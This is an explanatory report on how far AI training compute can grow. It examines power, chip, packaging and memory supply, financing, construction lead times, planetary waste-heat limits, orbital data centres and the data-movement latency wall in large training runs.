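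Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electric power has doubled every ten months, according to a September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient hardware accounts for the difference of about 1.4× a year.

### Why the largest run cannot keep growing fivefold

The largest training runs have grown 5× a year, and the supply of new chips has grown 2.5× a year. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power would double every year.

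Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took 0.25% of that amount.

| Largest share that one run could take | Doublings needed from 0.25% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the computing power of a company with 15% of the world's total | 4.9 | late 2030 |
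| All of that company's computing power | 5.9 | late 2031 |
| Every AI chip in the world for a year | 8.6 | mid-2034 |

OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that starting share is wrong by a factor of two, each date would move by one year.

A company can postpone the date by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years.

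Longer training runs also increase effective compute, but only up to a point. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date and can use only the methods and chips available when training starts. A longer run has more time to compute but must start earlier, with older technology. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate r, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−rL), which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates yearly gains of 3× for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware. This gives r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year and a best length of about 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months.

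If training runs lengthen by 1.4× a year, they should reach the best length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029, so longer runs could add only about 15% more compute after the end of 2026. If algorithms improve 10× a year, the best length drops to 4.6 months, and the longest runs may already be too long.

Developers can also shift computing power to training from other uses. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such shifts could sustain 5× growth in training for another one or two years. Training one model at several sites helps when no single site has enough electricity, but it doesn't increase the global chip supply.

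### A forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. It projected supply from manufacturers' plans and utilities' forecasts, assumed that one company could get 10% to 40% of it, and allowed two to nine months for the run. This gave a range for each of four constraints:

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
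| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It projected that power would be the first constraint to limit the size of training runs, followed by chips.

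The study started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grew 4× a year from there, the largest run would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. Grok 4 used three times that amount. At the same growth rate, the largest run would use 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, twice as much as the largest run known so far.

At 40% of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could perform 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, more than ten times what the path requires, so a lack of hardware does not explain that shortfall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have put much of their compute into experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a huge run. Testers also did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals, which weakened the case for relying on size alone.

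Data centres have grown faster than Epoch AI's researchers expected even a year ago. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) predicted that by the end of 2026 Colossus 2 would have more than twice the capacity of that month's largest site. Colossus 2 already has four times that site's capacity.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed in 2030 also starts from Llama 3.1. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, each drawing up to 1,700 watts including its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than Llama 3.1's. By 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per joule, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24,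 to about 6 gigawatts.

No single site will have that much power soon. The largest one under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. At that pace, the capacity of the largest site would double about every 16 months, compared with every ten months recently, although a fast builder could still start and finish a larger site by then. A company could also combine several sites. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If it meets that target with, for example, 12 gigawatts, and its sites can work together, half of that capacity would be enough to do the 2030 run three years early.

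Building a power plant takes less time than connecting it to the grid. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but in the United States new plants have recently waited about five years for permission to connect, and transmission lines take about ten years to build. Transformers can take two years to arrive. Money is less of an obstacle. An H100 GPU costs about $17,000 per kilowatt it draws, while a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, so AI companies can afford their own generation.

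The chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel does not expect power to hold back AI in the United States. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, the country can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. That building rate is plausible, since the country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year from 2000 to 2010. But there is still a queue for grid connections, and the chief executive of the utility NextEra has warned that gas pipelines could be an obstacle.

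### Chips, packaging and memory

The two main components of an AI chip are logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the two through advanced packaging, mainly using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

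Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC raised its capacity from about 15,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Industry rumours suggest it may reach at least 200,000 in 2027 (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026), although new equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. The shortage continued in July 2026, when TSMC's chief executive called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026).

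Memory became the tighter constraint in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Designers are buying more chips and putting more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from 141 in the earlier H200. All three memory suppliers have sold nearly everything they can make, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

AI companies can get more logic chips without waiting for new factories by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew about 2.5× a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6×. If AI's use of logic wafers also grows 1.6× a year, it will rise from 12% of the 2025 supply to all of it by around 2030. TSMC's expansion would delay the date when AI uses the whole supply, and larger chips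 would bring it forward. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that customers already wanted more of TSMC's two most advanced kinds of logic chips than it could make.

Chip supply has exceeded Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Epoch calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million if one company could get a fifth of them. The global stock was 20 million at the end of 2025 and would pass 100 million in late 2027 if it grew 2.5× a year.

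Packaging and memory have so far held back AI more than electricity has, although the forecast ranked electricity as the tighter limit. But the 2024 study described packaging and memory as the immediate bottlenecks and projected that power would become the main one later in the decade, which could still happen.

### Money

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The publication called capital the main bottleneck in its account of a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips.

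The large cloud companies are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The companies could then borrow, sell shares or use their reserves. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

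Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders have since committed nearly that amount. They charged 5.75% interest on most of the chip loans, where the chip supplier Broadcom covers much of the risk, and 8.5% on $4.5 billion without that protection. Anthropic is a favourable case, because its revenue has grown unusually fast and both Broadcom and Google agreed to support its deals. A slower-growing company without such partners would probably pay more to borrow.

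### Construction times

Epoch AI's analysis of lead times shows how the waiting time grows with the size of a company's investment:

| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
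| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly a year to the time a project takes, so investors who want to see a return before they pay for the next step wait longer each time. At 2.2× growth a year, OpenAI's $15 billion of computing equipment would grow to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

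Companies can sometimes build data centers quickly. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, and companies can save time by applying for permits before they have raised the money. The large sites that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt, including projections for unfinished sites. The 12-month projection for Colossus 2 was too optimistic. Colossus 2 was due to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, but in April it had only about a third of the computing power it had by November.

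### Will growth slow before 2030?

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that spending cannot keep rising at its recent pace. The cost of the largest training systems was growing 2.35× a year, a rate that would bring it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought companies could not pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4× a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth in training systems between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

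A commenter replied that chip production would keep expanding, and estimated later growth at 1.56× a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth would take 17 years. Another commenter expected no visible slowdown in AI progress until 2031 or 2032, because companies take time to learn how to use larger systems.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by looking at the supply of chips. Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's total, 4× growth will require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

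Revenue is the best evidence against an early slowdown. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and that spending is growing 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI. A $140 billion system, paid off over five years at 5.75% interest, would cost about $33 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue already exceeds that, although it also has to pay for staff and for serving customers. A $770 billion system would cost about $180 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Nesov's financial barrier has therefore probably moved from 2028 to 2030 or later.

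Revenue does less to relieve the shortage of chips. An advanced factory that a company orders at the end of 2026 will probably not produce much before 2031. Until then, a rich AI company can outbid other buyers, but its growth will approach that of the world's chip supply as its share rises. A slowdown in the largest runs from 5× a year towards 2.5× is therefore likely around 2028 to 2031, even if AI sells very well. Weak sales would slow them further. Over a decade, these rates lead to very different results:

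| Growth per year | What it would require | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | The largest runs keep taking a bigger share of the world's chips | 10 million-fold |
| 2.5× | Chip sales keep growing as they have since 2024 | 9,500-fold |
| 1.56× | Chip production and chip performance improve slowly | 85-fold |
| 1.4× | Budgets stay flat and chips get cheaper | 29-fold |

The growth in the first row is impossible, because the largest training run would need more than the world's supply of computing power within ten years. Growth that slows over time is more realistic. Two more years of 5× annual growth, followed by three at 2.5× and five at 1.5×, would multiply training compute about 3,000-fold.

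## How much energy can a planet or a star supply, and how much heat can it shed?

Beyond the next decade, the growth of computing depends on how much power people can collect and how much heat they can get rid of. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times that much power in sunlight, and the Sun gives off about 3 billion times as much as the Earth absorbs.

| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of human use |
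|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

Estimates of human energy use range from 18 trillion watts, in the physicist Tom Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022), to 23 trillion, in *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*. The other two rows follow from the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts this light over a disc of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres and, by Murphy's figure, reflects 29.3% of it. The Sun's total output is 1,360 watts per square metre multiplied by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit, 2.8 × 10²³ square metres.

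Forethought's estimate that solar power on Earth could raise human energy capture about 3,000-fold is optimistic. Clouds and air reflect or absorb some of the sunlight, so the ground receives about 185 watts per square metre on average. Today's panels turn about 20% of that into electricity, so covering the entire planet with them, oceans included, would yield about 950 times present energy use. A 3,000-fold increase would require covering the planet with panels of more than 60% efficiency, close to the physical maximum of about 70%. Even a hundredfold increase would require covering more than a third of all land with today's panels.

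### The Earth's heat balance

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a car or a chip. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. A warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance for an average square metre as:

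S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight and A is the share reflected, about 0.3. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun. Q is the waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and τ measures how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. For small amounts of waste heat, the warming is roughly T × Q/(S(1 − A)).

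Human energy use, spread over the Earth's surface, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundredfold rise would bring it to 4, about the same as the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Greenhouse gases have so far added 2.7. The equation gives 1.2 °C of warming for 4 watts per square metre, but it holds τ fixed, whereas warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists expect about 3 °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide, largely because of such feedbacks, and waste heat would cause similar feedbacks.

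At 3% growth a year, energy use would rise a hundredfold in 156 years. At 30%, it would take less than 18.

| Waste heat, watts per square metre | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (like doubling carbon dioxide) | 100 | 156 | 18 |
| 24 (runaway greenhouse, low estimate) | 600 | 216 | 24 |
| 50 (runaway greenhouse, higher estimate) | 1,300 | 243 | 27 |
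| 240 (equal to all absorbed sunlight) | 6,000 | 294 | 33 |

In a runaway greenhouse, water vapor from evaporating oceans traps so much heat that the planet cannot cool itself. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which this happens once sunlight increases by 10% to 21% or more, and the table converts those percentages into waste heat. Above the amount in the last row, the Earth would be hotter than today even if all sunlight were blocked, because it would have to radiate more heat than it does now.

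Oceans take decades to warm, so at 30% growth the temperature would lag behind the heat. Energy use would pass from the first row to the second in only seven years, however, which leaves little time to react to the warming. (These dates are for growth in energy use. Economic output can grow faster if each dollar of it takes less energy.)

### Which power sources add heat

Using coal, oil, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise stay stored. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because most of that sunlight would have missed the Earth. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses light that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers.

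Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power heats the planet by at most 0.3 watts for each watt collected. But they count all the light a panel absorbs as useful power, and call the result a lower bound. The heat per joule of electricity is the difference in reflectivity between ground and panel, divided by the panel's efficiency. The table's figures are calculated for panels that reflect 10% of the light.

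| Source | Heat added per joule of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion plant with a steam turbine, 33% efficient | 3 joules |
| Power beamed from space, 80% efficient receiver | 1.25 joules |
| 20% efficient panels on bright desert that reflects 30% | 1 joule |
| 40% efficient panels on the same desert | 0.5 joules |
| Panels on dark ground that reflects 10% | none |

Waste heat limits how much power fusion plants can supply, even though their fuel may well be limitless. If people accept no more than 4 watts per square metre of extra heating, fusion plants can release 2 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, about a third of which could be used as electricity first. Solar panels on dark surfaces could generate several times as much electricity before heat became a problem, but they would run short of space.

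A hundredfold rise in energy use is therefore a reasonable ceiling for a planet where people still want to live. With that much energy, conventional chips at their estimated efficiency limit could perform about 10³⁷ FLOP in a year, compared with 10³⁵ if they used as much energy as the whole world did in 2021.

### Published estimates

Murphy calculates what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. In about 400 years, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the Earth's surface would be at the boiling point of water. In 1,300 years, it would exceed the Sun's entire output. Murphy uses this calculation only to show that such growth cannot continue, and expects energy use to peak much sooner, possibly within decades.

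Abbot and Malani set the limit at the onset of a runaway greenhouse instead of the boiling point, which brings it forward to about 300 years from now. They also question the growth rate. If population stopped growing while income per person and energy efficiency kept their recent trends, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year and the limit would be more than a thousand years away. With slightly slower economic growth, the economy would never reach it. The date depends too heavily on the growth rate for any of these figures to be much use as a forecast.

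Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose energy use grows 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from 1800, when human energy use was about a thirtieth of today's, and assume that warming of 6 °C is enough to make most ecosystems collapse. By their equation, energy use would cause that much warming at about 520 times its present level, which it would take 212 years to reach at 3% annual growth and 24 years at 30%.

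They also put the most power such a civilisation could use at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. By the formula in their paper, this is between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 1 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 0.6 to 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases have already added more heat than that and the Earth is still habitable, so the figure must be too low, probably because of an error in units.

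Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, apply the argument to AI. They expect heat to become the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and money. They define total heat as present output, minus the heat from waste that AI eliminates, plus the heat that AI produces, and this total must stay below a planetary limit. They compare four paths: a world without AI, one that uses all the energy AI saves to run more AI, one that keeps much of the savings, and one in which heat rises to the limit. They favour the second, in which total heat stays near its present level.

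The paper never quantifies the planetary limit, and doing so weakens its case. The largest data centres draw about a gigawatt each, and two million of them would be needed to add 4 watts per square metre. Even if AI eliminated all present human energy use, that would free only 2 × 10¹³ watts, 1% of what a hundredfold rise would add. Zhu and Zhu also treat solar power as thermally safe wherever it is installed, which is wrong for dark panels on bright deserts.

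### Computing in orbit

Satellites can compute in space and send only the answers down, which leaves most of the heat outside the atmosphere. (At an altitude of 600 kilometres, the Earth fills about 30% of the sky, so radiators need to point away from it.) With no air or water to carry heat off, a satellite has to radiate it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power as

P = εσAT⁴

where A is now the radiating area and ε, at most 1, measures how well the surface radiates. Doubling the temperature cuts the area needed by a factor of 16, so designers want radiators as hot as the chips can bear.

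*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) uses a radiator temperature of 370 K. At that temperature, a perfect radiator sheds 1,063 watts per square metre. Shedding a gigawatt would take 0.94 square kilometres of surface, or half that area of panel if both sides radiate. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) assumes 350 K and allows for imperfect surfaces and a partly blocked view of space, which raises the figure to 1.5 square kilometres. Including heat from the satellite's other equipment and heat absorbed from the surroundings raises it to 2.5. The same design needs 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels, more than twice the radiator area.

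The radiators' weight may matter more than their size. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that new carbon-fibre radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for those of the International Space Station's era. Radiators that shed a gigawatt would then weigh between 3,000 and 6,000 tonnes instead of 77,000. Nobody has yet deployed such radiators at the necessary scale. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by mounting the chips behind the solar cells and using the back of each panel as the radiator.

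Very little AI hardware is in orbit so far. Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips on 1 October 2026 and plans a year of experiments (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026). On 25 November, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, with the first due by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and all of them by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026).

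SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists an average of 120 kilowatts of computing for each AI1 satellite, and 70 kilowatts per tonne. Tom's Hardware reports radiators of up to 110 square metres, a plausible size for shedding that much heat at about 370 K. AI1 is too big for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and depends on Starship, which is still in development.

Whether data centres in orbit can make money depends mostly on their mass. Turyshev assumes 40 kilograms per kilowatt and finds that the satellites could compete with data centres on the ground only if building and launching them cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At SpaceX's figure of 14 kilograms per kilowatt, that limit would be nearly three times as high. Launch alone cost around $1,000 per kilogram in April, according to Michigan Public (2026), which reported that Google wants $200. The consultancy Bain puts the threshold at $50 to $100,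 according to Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project*. Free sunlight would save relatively little, because by van Berkel's figures a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and uses only about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Van Berkel thinks that inference in orbit may be feasible but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive, because laser links between satellites carry too little data.

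The million satellites would together supply about 120 gigawatts, 0.6% of present human energy use. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of launching a million tonnes a year, enough for 100 gigawatts of computing. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so at that rate the fleet would level off at 500 gigawatts. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of these particles a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C. A million AI1 satellites, at about two tonnes each, would produce some 400,000 tonnes a year.

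### Collectors around the Sun

Forethought also considers capturing all the Sun's energy with a swarm of collectors around the whole star. The swarm would have to shed as much heat as the Sun gives off. An ideal swarm that radiated only outwards would settle at about 120 °C at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and at about 360 °C at Mercury's distance, which is far too hot for ordinary chips. To run at 350 K (77 °C), the swarm would need a radius 26% larger than that of the Earth's orbit and an area of 4.5 × 10²³ square metres.

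AI1's solar panels produce 250 watts per square metre, according to Quartz (2026). At 70 watts per kilogram, the satellite weighs 3.6 kilograms per square metre of panel. A complete swarm of these satellites would weigh 1.6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, about five times as much as Mercury. With collectors ten times lighter, the swarm would require about half of Mercury's mass.

The swarm would produce about 7 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity, 49 doublings above SpaceX's planned 120 gigawatts. Reaching that output would take 49 years if the industry doubled every year, 130 years at 30% annual growth and 1,150 years at 3%. Doubling every year would require factories in space that build more factories, and nobody has built one. Energy also limits the pace, because moving a kilogram from Mercury to the swarm's orbit takes about 800 megajoules, and a kilogram of AI1-type hardware in that orbit would need seven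 months to collect that much.

A partial swarm would be far easier to build. Collecting a billionth of the Sun's light would provide three times as much power as the Earth absorbs. At AI1's weight, the swarm would need about a trillion tonnes of material, the mass of an asteroid 10 kilometres across. Launching that much from the Earth at a million tonnes a year would take a million years, so nearly all of it would have to come from space.

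## Does moving data between chips cap the size of an AI system?

More chips and power help a training run only if the chips can work on it together. Training is a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last, and the chips have to exchange data many times within each step. In a large enough run, these exchanges take longer than the arithmetic.

A large language model has about a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (another name for parameters) and passes the results, or activations, to the next layer. In one training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. The computer then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the errors. It uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. A layer cannot start until the one before it has finished, and a training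 step cannot start until the previous step has adjusted the weights.

### Four ways to share the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide a training run among chips:

| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch, with its own copy of the model | Gradients for all the weights | Once per step |
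| Pipeline parallelism | A few of the layers | Activations | Whenever text moves on to another chip's layers |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer's weights | Partial results, which the chips add together | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a layer's "experts", blocks of weights that each process only some tokens | Activations, to and from the chosen expert | In every layer |

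A pipeline leaves chips idle while they wait for work. If eight chips form a pipeline and the batch is split into eight pieces, each chip is idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, this falls to 10%. Newer schedules fill the gaps with calculations that can be done later, but they still need about twice as many pieces as there are chips in the pipeline.

Large training runs combine several methods of dividing work among chips, because each method's overhead grows with the number of chips it divides the work among, while the total number of chips is the product of the numbers for each method. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 chips (64 × 8 × 8), using 64 copies of the model, with each copy's layers divided into eight groups and each layer split into eight slices.

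Adding chips also makes each chip's share of a multiplication smaller, and small multiplications are inefficient. Halving the sides of two square grids of numbers cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data that has to move only to a quarter. An H100 can do about 600 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one such number from memory. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that the grids need to be about 900 numbers wide to keep the chip busy.

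### The critical batch size

Developers could use more chips by processing a bigger batch of text in each training step. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, much as a bigger poll gives a more accurate result. While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps and leaves the total amount of text the same. Eventually the gradient is so accurate that adding more text to each batch helps little.

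The critical batch size is roughly the number of examples per step at which this happens. Researchers usually count it in tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it as the fewest tokens needed to train the model to a given accuracy, divided by the fewest steps needed to do so. If those minimums are 20 trillion tokens and 5 million steps, the critical batch size is 4 million tokens.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 for the progress that one step makes:

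progress = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A batch one-tenth of the critical size gives 9% of the maximum progress per step, a batch of the critical size gives 50%, and one ten times larger gives 91%. Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that therefore uses ten times as much text per step for only 1.8 times the progress.

This limit on useful batch size fixes the number of training steps. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per step, that takes 5 million steps. Finishing in three months leaves 1.6 seconds for each step. A model ten times larger needs ten times as many steps at the same batch size, which leaves only 0.16 seconds for each.

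### The latency wall

Eventually, the steps have to be so short that the delays in exchanging data leave too little time to finish them. In a model with 120 layers, each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so each step requires 480 in a row. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one multiplication on an A100, the chip before the H100, and allowed 9 microseconds to include the exchange between chips. One step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.

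Three months allows 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, they cover 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is enough for a model with 360 trillion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI rounds this to 2 × 10³¹.

In general, the largest possible number of parameters is

N = tB / (80Lτ)

where t is the length of the run, B the batch size, L the number of layers and τ the delay per multiplication. The run takes 120N² FLOP, so the limit depends on the square of each quantity. Doubling the batch size raises it fourfold, and so does halving the number of layers. Mistakes in the inputs also count twice over, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider such estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

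A training run would have to be about 40,000 times larger than Grok 4's to reach the wall. If training compute grows 3,000-fold over the next ten years, the largest run will still be less than a tenth of that size. Developers would probably run out of money sooner, because a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

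Data movement makes a training run expensive long before it makes the run impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training on H100s in groups of eight, with fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. Their program searched all combinations of the four methods for the fastest. They assumed a three-month run, chips that never fail, and a network simplified to only its large multiplications.

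Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run, the chips ran at less than 80% of the speed that a single chip can sustain. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the threshold was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older A100 did slightly better than the H100 on ordinary models, because Nvidia had sped up the arithmetic more than the links between chips.

A developer can still go past this threshold by paying more. A cluster with ten times as many chips might work about five times as fast. At the latency wall, however, extra chips don't make the cluster any faster.

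The simulation also tested better hardware:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links among all the chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Shorter delays and fast links | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Shorter delays and unlimited network capacity | 9 × 10³¹ |

Reducing latency and speeding up links together helps much more than doing either alone. A tenfold cut in latency would be hard, since latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant feature of chips. It would leave a delay of 0.9 microseconds. Light travels 270 metres in that time, so chips that share a layer would have to be less than 270 metres apart.

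The three-month assumption is probably too strict. If the most useful length of a run is eight or nine months, a developer could train for about three times as long. By the same square rule, the efficient range would then extend to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP even on H100s, which is also the size Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

### Larger batches and shallower models

The biggest uncertainty in these figures is how fast batch size grows. The baseline assumes it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run a million times larger would use batches ten times larger. The number of layers grows at a similar rate, and the two effects roughly cancel. Under a faster rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek, batch size grows with about the cube root of compute, and efficient training extends to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic. Epoch AI also tried a rule from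 late 2024 in which batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, which moved the threshold to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Later measurements support this kind of growth, though only in small models. *Power Lines* found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens. It gives the 2024 rule as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of tokens. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the rule gives about 140 million tokens per batch, five times the baseline figure. But the rule was fitted to a model with 302 million parameters, and this run would train one about 40,000 times larger.

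*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) hints that the rule may be too cautious. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the rule gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens, but the error hardly changed between batches of 256,000 and 2 million. However, the training method was different, and researchers do not all define the critical batch size the same way.

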